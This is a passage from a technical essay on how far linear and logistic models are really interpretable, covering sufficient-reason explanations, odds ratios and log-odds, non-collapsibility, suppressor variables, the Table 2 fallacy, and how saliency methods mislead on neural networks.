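Bassan and colleagues suggest dividing inputs into ranges and rounding the coefficients, which can make some of the hard questions tractable. Credit scorecards already use both techniques, though doing so makes the model coarser.

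These results describe the worst possible models, and a model trained on real data may be much easier to explain. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, tested this on GAMs whose curves are neural networks. They used a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output over a range of inputs, to narrow down the lowest point of each curve until they could put the inputs in order. On three datasets, one about breast cancer and two about credit, the smallest sufficient reasons had about four to six inputs on average and took between 36 seconds and just over five minutes to find. Discarding inputs in a fixed, arbitrary order left 12 to 17 inputs. The guarantees cover only limited changes around each case, so they are weaker than guarantees over all possible inputs.

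People usually read such a model by plotting its curves, but a plot can miss a narrow dip that would reverse the decision. The researchers also tested a version of this approach, replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve. This took five to seven seconds per case, but the verifier confirmed only 31 percent of the resulting reasons on one credit dataset and 25 percent on the other.

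For ordinary networks, practical experience so far matches the theory more closely. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* describes finding the smallest sufficient reasons for these networks as infeasible even for toy examples, and verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. But verifiers are improving quickly, and the hardness proofs do not rule out fast methods for the networks people actually train.

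### Adding interactions back

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models between these two kinds, which add up small neural networks that may each take a few inputs at once. The paper proves that finding the smallest sufficient reason for these models is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even with a fixed limit on the number of inputs per network. In the worst case, the problem is as hard as it is for an unrestricted network.

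In their example, sorting fails because two terms share an input. The terms are −2 and 3 when the input is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so the input cannot make it negative. A program that added the lowest value of each term separately would get −4, so a correct program has to evaluate terms together when they share inputs.

The difficulty is manageable if the interactions form small, separate groups. A program can treat each group as one term and then search for the best set of inputs to fix. Refaeli and colleagues tried this on nine datasets with interactions between pairs of inputs, again allowing only limited changes around each case. On every dataset, their sufficient reasons were smaller on average than those from two methods that discard inputs one by one. On German credit data, the average reason contained 31 percent of the inputs, compared with 55 and 66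 percent for the other methods.

Restricting the interactions lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with models that included every possible pair, and on some datasets it raised accuracy slightly. A modeller may therefore be able to keep a few important interactions without making exact explanations impractical. The method had much more trouble finishing when terms could have four inputs, because the groups became larger.

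### Quick answers that are hard to use

A computer can sort a million weights almost instantly, but a linear model with a million inputs still fails Lipton's test of simulatability. The explanation itself can also be too long. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and a threshold of 1,250. The first input has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1 each. When every input is 1, the smallest sufficient reason contains 251 inputs: the first and any 250 others. That is far above the limit of about nine that the paper takes from Miller. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that long explanations also slowed people down and left them less satisfied in a study of 100 participants.

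A reason can be much shorter if it only has to make the answer nearly certain. If coin flips decide the other 999 inputs, about 500 of them will be 1, twice as many as the classifier needs. Fixing the first input alone therefore gives a yes with a probability above 99.9999 percent. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, a computer can find the smallest such reason in polynomial time, provided the user accepts a small tolerance in the required probability. The same task is hard for decision trees and networks. But the proof assumes that each input is an independent, fair coin flip, which describes loan applicants poorly, because their debts and missed payments tend to go together. Subercaseaux and colleagues also report that the method takes a lot of computation in practice for 500 inputs, even with a tolerance of ten percentage points.

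A decision can also have too many sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their procedure on 37 datasets with naive Bayes classifiers, which are linear once probabilities are converted to logarithms. Finding one smallest sufficient reason took at most a few tens of microseconds. They then listed every sufficient reason from which no input could be removed, stopping at a million per case, and found about 29,000 on average. All of these are correct, so someone explaining a decision still needs another way to choose among them.

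## From the sum to a probability

The contributions in a logistic regression are measured in log-odds, but borrowers and doctors mostly think in probabilities. Converting the contributions to probabilities one at a time is harder than converting their total, because the logistic function is curved.

In the original loan model, the woman's default probability is 40.6 percentage points above the reference applicant's. If we change his record to match hers one input at a time, the probability rises by these percentage points:

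| Order of change | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 33.2 | 7.4 | 40.6 |
| Debt ratio first | 36.0 | 4.6 | 40.6 |

The order matters even though this model has no interaction term, because the curve creates interactions on the probability scale. A lender that wants to divide the 40.6 points between the two inputs therefore needs a sharing rule.

### Odds ratios and slopes

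One exact reading of a coefficient uses odds, which are p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3, or 3 to 1. Since the linear predictor η is the logarithm of the odds, the odds are e^η. Raising an input by one unit adds its coefficient β to the linear predictor, so

new odds = e^(η + β) = e^η × e^β

One more unit of an input with coefficient β multiplies the odds by e^β, whatever the other inputs are. Statisticians call e^β the odds ratio. In the loan model, each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

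The effect on the probability depends on where a person starts. Differentiating the logistic formula gives the slope:

change in p per unit of x ≈ β × p(1 − p)

At a probability of 0.5 the slope is a quarter of the coefficient, and at 0.01 it is only about a hundredth.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model puts Alice's risk of a bad outcome at 0.10 and Bob's at 0.25, and anyone at 0.5 or above counts as high-risk. Both want to know what happens if a certain input goes up by one unit. Its coefficient is 1.61, so the odds ratio is 5, meaning that the increase multiplies each person's odds by 5. Alice's odds go from 1 to 9 up to 5 to 9, which is a probability of 5/14, or 0.357. Bob's go from 1 to 3 up to 5 to 3, which is a probability of 5/8, or 0.625. Alice stays low-risk and Bob becomes high-risk, although both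 received the same coefficient as an explanation.

Dervovic and colleagues call the calculation laborious. It is easier with whole-number odds than with the decimals they use, and easier still in log-odds, where the high-risk threshold is zero. Alice moves from −2.20 to −0.59 and Bob from −1.10 to 0.51. But Alice and Bob know their risks as probabilities, so they would need a logarithm to convert them to log-odds before adding.

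The slope formula avoids logarithms but is less accurate. It gives increases of 0.145 for Alice and 0.302 for Bob, while the true increases are 0.257 and 0.375. The estimates are too low because the curve gets steeper as their probabilities approach 0.5. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, describes the slope as often a decent approximation to the effect of a one-unit change, but it is a poor one here because the coefficient, 1.61, is large.

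### Other link functions

Linear regression leaves the sum unchanged (the identity link), so its coefficients are in the units of the outcome. In a house-price example from AIhub's *Building trust in AI* (2024), every extra square foot adds about $150 to the predicted price, whatever the size of the house. If a logistic regression instead predicts whether the price exceeds $300,000, the effect of an extra square foot on the predicted probability is not constant.

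Poisson regression uses a logarithm as its link, so one more unit of a feature with coefficient β multiplies the expected count by e^β, the rate ratio. If the coefficient is 0.69, one more unit doubles the expected count, whether from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20. The size of the increase still depends on the starting count, but most people can work out the doubling in their heads.

People often read an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a trial of subsidies for malaria tests, in which 51 percent of people with a fever got tested without the subsidy and 73.8 percent with it. The risk ratio, one probability divided by the other, is 1.45. The odds ratio is 2.7. If testing had become 2.7 times as likely, 138 percent of people would have been tested, which is impossible. The two ratios are close only when the outcome is rare. If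 a risk goes from 1 to 2 percent, for instance, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02.

### Replacing the curve with a straight line

Dervovic and colleagues propose getting rid of the curve. Their linearised additive model keeps the coefficients of a trained logistic regression but calculates the probability as

p = 1/2 + η / 5.2

It then clips the result, so values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. The line reaches these limits when the linear predictor is about −2.6 or 2.6.

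To find this constant, they fitted three straight pieces to the logistic curve, minimizing the total squared error over all values of the linear predictor. The outer pieces must lie flat at 0 and 1, because otherwise the total error would be infinite. The middle piece must equal one half where the linear predictor is zero, because the curve is symmetric around that point. The only unknown left is the width of the middle piece, which they found numerically. The result fits the curve best as a whole, but not necessarily for a particular lender, whose applicants may be concentrated in one part of it.

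Dividing a coefficient by 5.2 now gives the change in probability per unit. For the coefficient of 1.61, the change is 0.31 for both Alice and Bob. Dervovic and colleagues add this to the original risks and get 0.41 and 0.56. The linearised model also changes the starting risks, to 0.08 and 0.29, so strictly its new risks are 0.39 and 0.60. Either way, Alice stays low-risk and Bob becomes high-risk.

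The line is never more than about seven percentage points from the curve, but the largest errors come at the ends, where the model rounds risks below 7 percent to 0 and risks above 93 percent to 1. A borrower with a 6 percent chance of default then gets the same prediction as one with a 0.1 percent chance, which would be a serious problem for a lender that sets interest rates by risk. Adding one unit may also leave the prediction unchanged for a person in these ranges. Dervovic and colleagues suggest stopping slightly short of 0 and 1, which avoids false certainty but still gives these borrowers the same prediction. They also suggest widening the middle piece, which makes the line fit the curve less well.

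The tests covered 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets, 13 of them slices of data from one company, Lending Club. The measure of how well each model ranks cases was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a random bad case a higher risk than a random good one. Linearising lowered the AUC by an estimated 0.003 at most. A small loss is to be expected for a single logistic regression, because the line never reverses the order of two cases and only creates ties among those it clips.

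Predicted probabilities also became slightly less accurate, by about 0.005 on average. But on the Lending Club data, one linearised model gave a risk of exactly 0 or 1 in more than 80 percent of cases. The original models' predictions on this data were already close to 0 or 1, probably because the inputs included money recovered after a default.

### Testing both versions on people

Earlier user studies, including experiments on apartment prices, used linear regression, so they did not test the conversion to probabilities. Dervovic and colleagues tested it with a survey of AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase. They invited 101 people, and 46 responded. The analysis covers the 36 who successfully completed the training examples and answered more than 35 percent of the test scenarios.

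Each of the six scenarios showed the coefficients of two models with two inputs, both models' outputs for one case, and a change to one of the inputs. One model was a logistic regression and the other was its linearised version. Participants did not know this and never saw either formula, but the training examples showed how the outputs responded to a few changes. They had to predict whether each output would rise or fall, and whether it would change by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They could also answer "I don't know" for the size of the change.

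| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Direction of the change | Success rate 3 to 16 percentage points higher for the linearised model (95% confidence interval) |
| Size of the change | Success rate 23 to 50 percentage points higher for the linearised model (95% confidence interval) |
| Which model was easier to use | Most chose neither, 13 the linearised model and one the logistic regression |

When asked about the size of the change, participants most often answered "I don't know" for the logistic regression, and correct answers were the least common. For the linearised model, most answers were correct.

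Dervovic and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of reasoning in log-odds, but the missing formula probably explains part of it. In one scenario, an input rises by 3.455. Its coefficient in the linearised model is 0.058, and multiplying the two gives 0.20, which is one of the listed answers. Its coefficient in the logistic regression is 0.301, and the same multiplication gives 1.04, which cannot be a change in probability. The true change is about 0.13, or about 0.17 when the input rises by the same amount from a higher starting point. A participant who multiplied would therefore get the linearised model right and the logistic regression wrong, and the survey didn't explain that the second product was in log-odds.

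The instructions also encouraged participants to use intuition and not to spend too long on calculations, though calculators were allowed. So the study is good evidence that even experienced people cannot predict a logistic regression's output from its coefficients alone. It is weaker evidence about people who have the formula and time to use it.

The result for direction is harder to explain, because the two models' coefficients always have the same signs and the same rule therefore gives the right direction for both.

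### Odds ratios in pooled groups

Knowing the formula does not protect a reader from another problem with odds ratios. Suppose that an exposure raises the risk of an illness in two groups of equal size, and that it is equally common in both:

| | Risk without exposure | Risk with exposure | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 9 |
| Second group | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 9 |
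| Both groups together | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.33 | 5.44 |

The mix of the two groups is the same among exposed and unexposed people, so there is no confounding. The difference in risk is 0.4 in each group and overall, and the pooled risk ratio lies between those of the two groups. But the odds ratio is 9 in each group and 5.44 when the groups are pooled. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* gives an example in which the odds ratio is 3 for both men and women but 2.83 overall. No weighted average of the two groups' odds ratios can give 2.83, because they are both 3.

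This happens because pooling averages probabilities, not log-odds. The groups have log-odds of −2.2 and 0 without the exposure, and 0 and 2.2 with it. Averaging the log-odds would give a rise from −1.1 to 1.1, the same 2.2 as in each group. But the pooled probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 have log-odds of −0.85 and 0.85, a rise of 1.7. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) shows that this shrinkage increases as the groups' starting risks move further apart.

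This comes from the logistic link, not the weighted sum. According to *Regression and Causality* (2020), the risk ratio from a Poisson regression, which uses a log link, is collapsible.

The effect is often small. In an example from *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026), an exposure doubles the risk of a disease from 20 to 40 percent in men and from 10 to 20 percent in women. The odds ratio is 2.43 before adjusting for sex and 2.50 afterwards. Pearce considers the problem trivial for rare diseases, and the same reasoning applies to loans that seldom default. The problem can matter much more for common outcomes such as going to university.

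### Comparing coefficients between models

A logistic regression fitted to the table above, with exposure as its only input, would have a coefficient of 1.69, the logarithm of 5.44. Adding group as a second input would raise the exposure coefficient to 2.20, the logarithm of 9, although group and exposure are unrelated. In a linear regression, adding an input unrelated to exposure would not change the exposure coefficient.

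Mood shows the same thing with artificial data on who goes to university. IQ has a coefficient of 0.80 when it is the only input and 0.99 when sex is added, even though IQ and sex are uncorrelated in the data. She explains this by supposing that each student has a hidden propensity to go to university, and goes if it is above zero. The propensity is the linear predictor plus a random part, which covers everything the model leaves out. The data do not determine the scale of this propensity, so logistic regression fixes the variance of the random part at 3.29. When a new input explains some of the random part, that variance cannot shrink, so the coefficients grow.

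If an omitted input is unrelated to the one of interest, the estimated coefficient is approximately

b₁ = β₁ × √(3.29 / (3.29 + β₂² × variance of x₂))

where β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients in the full model and x₂ is the omitted input. With β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2 and a variance of 1, the formula gives 0.67. In Mood's 1,000 simulations the average was even lower, at 0.61.

A researcher therefore cannot conclude, when a coefficient grows after an input is added, that the new input had been masking an effect. A shrinking coefficient is more informative, because the change of scale can only push coefficients away from zero. Comparisons between groups have the same problem. If school grades have a larger coefficient in one country than in another, grades may matter more there, or the other inputs may simply predict university entry better. Within a single model, leaving out unrelated inputs does not affect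 the signs of the coefficients or their relative sizes.

Karlson, Popham and Holm (2021), in *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits*, discuss a method for comparing a smaller model with a larger one by expressing the smaller model's coefficient on the larger model's scale. Any remaining difference between the coefficients then comes from the relationship between the inputs, provided that the inputs do not interact.

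Another option is to report an input's average marginal effect, which is its coefficient times the average of p(1 − p) over all the cases. In another of Mood's artificial datasets, adding an unrelated input raised a coefficient from 0.626 to 1.005, but the average marginal effect barely changed, from 0.143 to 0.142. The new input pushed the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, where p(1 − p) is smaller, and this offset the larger coefficient.

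An ordinary linear regression on the yes-or-no outcome also gives 0.143. Mood concludes that logistic regression is "just a complicated detour" for someone who wants only the average effect. The linear regression can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, but she considers this serious only if it happens often.

An average also hides how the effect varies along the curve. Alice and Bob would get the same number, although their risks rise by different amounts. Mood therefore recommends reporting both an average effect and the effect for people with particular characteristics. According to Mood's *Logistic regression* (2017), reporting practice has changed widely since her 2010 article.

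### The case for log-odds

In *Logistic regression*, Buis (2015) replies that coefficients should change when the model gains information. A probability measures how likely an event seems given what we know. With more relevant inputs, predictions can move closer to 0 or 1, which leaves more room for each input to have an effect. On this view, the stability of average marginal effects is a fault. Buis agrees with Mood that comparing coefficients between models with different inputs is a problem, but he defends comparing them between groups. He argues that if men's careers are more predictable than women's, a larger coefficient for men correctly describes how much more their probabilities can move.

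This is a good defence of the odds ratio as a description of a model. It also means a coefficient is incomplete without a list of the other inputs. Two lenders could publish different coefficients for missed payments just because one lender's model also includes applicants' incomes.

A second argument for log-odds is that a large effect on probability can't be the same at every starting risk. Adding Alice's increase of 0.257 to a risk of 0.90 would give a probability above 1, and so would doubling a risk of 0.6. An odds ratio of 5 can apply to any starting risk, and takes 0.90 to 0.978. Log-odds are also convenient for combining evidence. By Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence each multiply the odds, so their effects add in log-odds.

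The odds ratio is constant in a logistic regression without interactions because the modeller built it that way, but real effects may not be constant in log-odds. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) cites some researchers who find a constant odds ratio more plausible when outcomes are common, and others who recommend assuming a constant risk ratio unless there is evidence against it. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) notes that nobody has proposed a general biological mechanism that would keep either ratio, or the difference in risk, the same across populations.

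For someone making a decision, the probability usually matters more than the odds ratio. In an example from Karlson and colleagues, the odds ratio is 2.67 in two groups, but the probability rises from 20 to 40 percent in one and from 90 to 96 percent in the other. A patient considering a treatment with those effects would want to know which group she was in.

An explanation can use both scales, as long as it labels them. The lender could list the woman's contributions in log-odds or points, where they add up exactly, and then give the probability for any change she asks about. With one fewer missed payment, for example, her default risk would fall from 57 to 38 percent. She can understand that drop without knowing what log-odds are, but she cannot add it to the drop from a lower debt ratio to find the effect of both changes. Researchers who test explanation methods on logistic regressions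 face the same choice of scale.

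## What a coefficient says about the outcome in the world

In the loan model, each missed payment adds 0.8 to the linear predictor. This describes the model exactly, but people often want to draw conclusions about borrowers from it too. Even in a model that predicts as well as possible, the coefficient alone does not establish that people who miss payments default more often, which is a claim about the data, or that missing a payment makes a person more likely to default, which is a claim about causes.

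### A large weight on an input with no information

Imagine two electrodes on a patient's head. One picks up a brain signal mixed with the patient's heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = signal + heartbeat
x₂ = heartbeat

A model can recover the signal by subtracting the heartbeat, x₂, from x₁, so the best weights are 1 and −1. If the signal is 3 and the heartbeat is 5, then x₁ is 8, x₂ is 5, and 8 − 5 = 3. The two weights are equally large, but if the heartbeat is independent of the signal, x₂ by itself carries no information about the signal. The model uses x₂ only to remove noise from x₁. Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable.

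In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) simulate two brain conditions that differ in the average reading of one channel but not of another. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding them cancels some of it. The best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, so ranking the channels by weight would put the uninformative one first. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, the other has 0.04, and the weighted sum has 0.92. More data would not change the ranking, because these weights are already the best for classification. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

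A suppressor's weight can be smaller than this. If the second electrode also had its own noise, as strong as the heartbeat, its best weight would be half the size of the first electrode's.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, have an example that turns out to be a logistic regression. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, and what they eat for breakfast is unrelated to whether they have it. By Bayes' rule, the best possible predictor is

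η = −43.73 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates

A patient with a reading of 125 has an 81 percent chance of diabetes if she ate 30 grams of carbohydrate and a 3 percent chance if she ate 60. The negative coefficient for carbohydrate makes sense, because a big breakfast can raise the reading of someone who doesn't have diabetes. It doesn't mean that a big breakfast prevents diabetes.

### Turning weights into patterns

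Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A backward model, such as a logistic regression, calculates the signal from the readings. A forward model describes how the signal produces the readings, and its coefficients, called the activation pattern, show which inputs contain the signal. They prove that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model. When there is only one signal, the pattern is

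a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

where w is the list of weights, ŝ is the weighted sum they produce, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the inputs. The result is each input's covariance with the model's output, divided by the variance of that output.

In the electrode example, suppose that the signal has a variance of 1, the heartbeat has a variance of 4, and the two are independent. The first electrode then has a variance of 5, the second has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying by the weights gives

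first electrode: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1
second electrode: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The output is the signal, with a variance of 1, so the pattern is 1 and 0. It would be the same for any other variances. If the heartbeat tended to rise with the signal, the second entry would be above zero, which would also be right because the second electrode would then carry information about the signal.

Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors, in which noise and an unrelated distractor made up 90 percent of the mix. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, and transforming the weights raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. The untransformed weights were consistently large in one area with no signal, so a significance test would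 have wrongly indicated a signal there.

The simulation also shows that this problem can affect models with few non-zero weights, which people often consider the most interpretable. Such a model can extract a signal from a few sensors even if many others contain it, and some of the sensors it uses may be suppressors.

In the simulation, a simpler method, calculating the covariance between each sensor and the outcome, did about as well as the transformation. Both methods consider inputs one at a time, so they show where the signal is but not how the model combines the readings.

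### Inputs that move together

Lipton's flu example, in which the coefficient for vaccination changes sign, does not need a suppressor that measures pure noise. It only needs people at high risk of flu to get vaccinated more often. Here are some invented numbers for 2,000 people:

| | Vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated | Flu among the vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 high-risk people | 800 | 20% | 10% |
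| 1,000 low-risk people | 200 | 4% | 2% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 7.2% | 8.4% |

A logistic regression with vaccination as its only input gives vaccination a coefficient of about 0.17, because vaccinated people get flu more often overall. Adding the risk group as an input changes the coefficient to about −0.8. Both numbers describe the data correctly, but the first compares groups with very different proportions of high-risk people. Lipton mentions old age, infancy and immunodeficiency as inputs that could change the coefficient in this way. The change of scale that Mood describes cannot explain the change from positive to negative, because it never reverses a coefficient's sign.

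Adding a variable to a model can also reveal an association that didn't appear without it. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses a classic dataset in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients died, so treatment has a coefficient of zero when it is the only predictor. But treated patients died slightly less often among both men and women, and adding sex to the logistic regression changes the coefficient to −0.18. Women died more often than men and made up a larger share of the treated group than of the untreated group, which hid the benefit.

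If the treatment works, its coefficient of −0.18 is more informative than its overall association of zero. Carbohydrates in the diabetes example also have a negative coefficient and no overall association, but their coefficient is misleading because they only remove noise. The transformation gives both inputs a value of zero or almost zero. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the data were generated.

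Correlated inputs can also hide an effect they share. Researchers often put several measures of a person's socioeconomic position in one model. According to *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position*, people then read each coefficient as the effect of what is unique to that measure. No coefficient represents what the measures have in common, although that may be the main thing the researchers wanted to study.

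### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often list all the coefficients of a model in their second table. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain why readers should not interpret them all as the same kind of effect. In their example, researchers want to know whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over ten years. Age and smoking may affect both, so the researchers include them:

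log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

Suppose that age affects smoking, that both affect HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. If nothing else is going on, β₁ is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds of stroke. But β₂ is only part of the effect of smoking. The model holds HIV status fixed, so β₂ leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. Similarly, β₃ leaves out the effects of age that work through smoking and HIV.

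The loan model could have the same problem. Suppose that raising a person's debt ratio by ten percentage points causes 0.25 more missed payments on average. This adds 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 to the linear predictor, on top of the 0.3 from debt itself. The total effect of the extra debt is then about 0.5, but the table of coefficients lists only 0.3.

Unrecorded causes make coefficients even harder to interpret. Suppose stress leads people to smoke and also causes strokes, but has no other connection to HIV. Westreich and Greenland show that β₁ is still correct, because the model accounts for smoking and age, but β₂ now includes some of the effect of stress. Less obviously, β₃ is wrong too. If age and stress both make people smoke more, people who smoke a pack a day are more likely to be stressed if they are younger, because age explains less of their smoking. β₃ compares older and younger people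 who smoke the same amount, so it also reflects their different levels of stress.

Smoking here is a collider, a variable affected by two others. Glucose is a collider in the diabetes example, which is why carbohydrates and diabetes become negatively related among people with the same glucose reading.

One model therefore generally cannot estimate the total effect of each of its inputs, because, as *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains, it has to make the same adjustments for all of them. Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting separate models for the other inputs and stating clearly which effects are total and which are direct. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, goes further, calling the coefficients of the adjustment variables "not worth reporting". That advice is reasonable for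 a study of one cause, but it would be bad for a lender whose model uses every coefficient to decide who gets a loan.

### The same problem in opaque models

Neural networks can use suppressors too. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, simulated an outcome that depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. One input is the first signal plus some noise, another is the second signal minus the same noise, and a third is the noise alone. The best classifier is

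(x₁ − x₃) × (x₂ + x₃)

which is positive when the signs match. They tried three explanation methods on 2,500 cases: the slopes of the classifier, a version of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs around one case. All three gave substantial importance to x₃, the pure noise.

Their own method, PatternLocal, starts with the weights from a method such as LIME and then applies a version of the Haufe transformation, using training cases close to the one being explained. This reduced the importance of x₃ to almost zero. They also tested it on 40,000 artificial images in which a classifier had to recognise simple block shapes against a noisy background. Smoothing the noise turned background pixels near the shapes into suppressors. PatternLocal did much better than the other explanation methods on the nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate on a smoothed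 background, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which ignore the classifier. It also needs suitable training data and images that line up with each other, as brain scans do.

Another approach, called whitening, removes the correlations between inputs before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five whitening techniques with 16 explanation methods on similar images. The models were a logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. On average, three of the techniques made the explanations nearly as good as they were with uncorrelated backgrounds, but the improvement was inconsistent across explanation methods.

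Clark and colleagues also calculated the best weights for a problem with one informative input and one suppressor. Only partial regression, which replaces each input with the part that the other inputs cannot predict, reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. In the electrode example, the first input would become x₁ − x₂, which is the signal itself. The model would still depend on the second electrode, but the coefficients would not show this because the subtraction would happen before the weights apply. The result does not extend to problems with more inputs, and partial regression was among the least effective techniques on the images.

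Explanations of neural networks can also fail in a way that has little to do with suppressors. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the data:

| Version | Dogs with a watermark | Cats with a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark is a clue | 80% | 20% |
| Watermark is not a clue | 50% | 50% |
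| No watermark | 0% | 0% |

The networks that could use the watermark as a clue did so. Their AUC was 0.92 on photographs with the same clue but fell to 0.79 when cats and dogs had watermarks equally often. The researchers then applied five explanation methods and measured how much importance each gave to the watermarked area relative to the whole image. If these methods reveal what a network has learned, the area should get much more importance in the networks that relied on it.

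The area where the watermark appears got only slightly more importance in networks for which the watermark was a clue than in networks for which it was not. This difference in training explained 2 to 3 percent of the variation in importance, while whether the test photograph had a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent. A watermark roughly doubled the area's importance. The networks trained without any watermarks gave the area the most importance. For some methods, storing dark pixels as high numbers instead of low ones reversed the watermark's effect, although the picture was the same.

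Clark and colleagues conclude that the explanations mainly reflect how much something stands out in the image. They tested standard image networks with the explanation methods' default settings, so the result may not apply to a table of loan records. But this failure is more serious than a misleading coefficient, because the weight on a suppressor correctly describes the model, while these explanations barely differed between a network that relied on the watermark and one that did not.

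### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe argue that no method can solve the suppressor problem from the data and the model alone. Considering inputs one at a time avoids the problem but misses interactions. For example, if the outcome is whether two coins match, neither coin is informative without the other.

The proposed cc-Shapley method modifies Shapley values, the averages on which SHAP is based. It starts from a version in which an input's value is the average change in the expected outcome when someone learns that input, given various sets of other inputs. Once the doctor knows a patient's glucose, learning that she had a big breakfast lowers the estimated chance of diabetes, so carbohydrates get a negative value. cc-Shapley instead treats the other inputs as if somebody had set them from outside. A glucose level that somebody set is no longer evidence of diabetes, so learning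 about breakfast changes nothing, and carbohydrates get a value of zero. Breakfast still helps the doctor interpret a glucose reading, but this now counts towards the importance of glucose.

In a second artificial example, the inputs are body mass index (BMI) and two measures of blood sugar. The ordinary values make a high BMI look protective against diabetes, while the causal ones make it a risk factor, as doctors would expect. Martin and Haufe also simulated 3,000 linear systems with eight inputs each and measured how one input's coefficient changed when they took a second input into account. When the second input was mainly a collider, the ordinary coefficient usually changed a lot, but the causal one stayed the same.

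The method needs a diagram of what causes what. In the simulations, an algorithm could infer the diagram from the data because the systems were linear and had a suitable kind of noise. In general, drawing the diagram takes expert knowledge, and a mistake in it could produce a new misleading explanation. The basic method also has to fit two models for every input and every set of other inputs, which is impractical when there are many inputs.

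### Is linear regression a white box?

In *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, Salih and Wang (2024) conclude from problems like these that linear models should be treated the same as complex ones when explaining them. One of their main arguments is that a coefficient is normally read as the effect of changing one input while the others stay constant, but such a change may hardly ever happen when inputs are strongly correlated, as they often are in medicine.

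Salih and Wang also argue, less convincingly, that linear models cannot explain individual cases or show how inputs contribute to each class. Each input's contribution to a linear model's prediction does explain the individual case, and in a logistic regression an input's contribution to "no" is its contribution to "yes" with the sign reversed. Salih and Wang acknowledge that all their points could apply to any machine learning model. Those points are reasons to be careful with linear models, but they do not make linear models as opaque as neural networks.

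Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, make the narrower claim that linear models are not always interpretable. They accept that these models can be interpretable when all inputs measure the same kind of thing, but note that correlations can make the weights misleading even then. The two electrodes are an example, since both measure voltage. Huber et al. also point out that a penalty that removes correlated inputs may keep an effect and discard its cause.

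Huber and colleagues recommend paying more attention to decision trees and logical rules. These don't add up different kinds of quantities, but they can still use suppressors. The natural rule for the electrodes is to answer yes if the first reading is far enough above the second, and this rule uses the uninformative electrode just as the weighted sum does.

The best defence of the coefficients is that they show how the model's output would change if an input changed, which the pattern does not. If the second electrode came loose and read zero, the heartbeat would no longer cancel out and the model's output would be wrong. This error can be calculated exactly from the electrode's weight of −1, but someone who saw only its zero in the pattern might conclude that the electrode doesn't matter. Similarly, a patient who exaggerated her breakfast would get a lower predicted risk of diabetes, and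 anyone checking the model for this weakness would need to know the coefficient. The weights are therefore the right thing to look at when maintaining the model, and the pattern when studying the brain.

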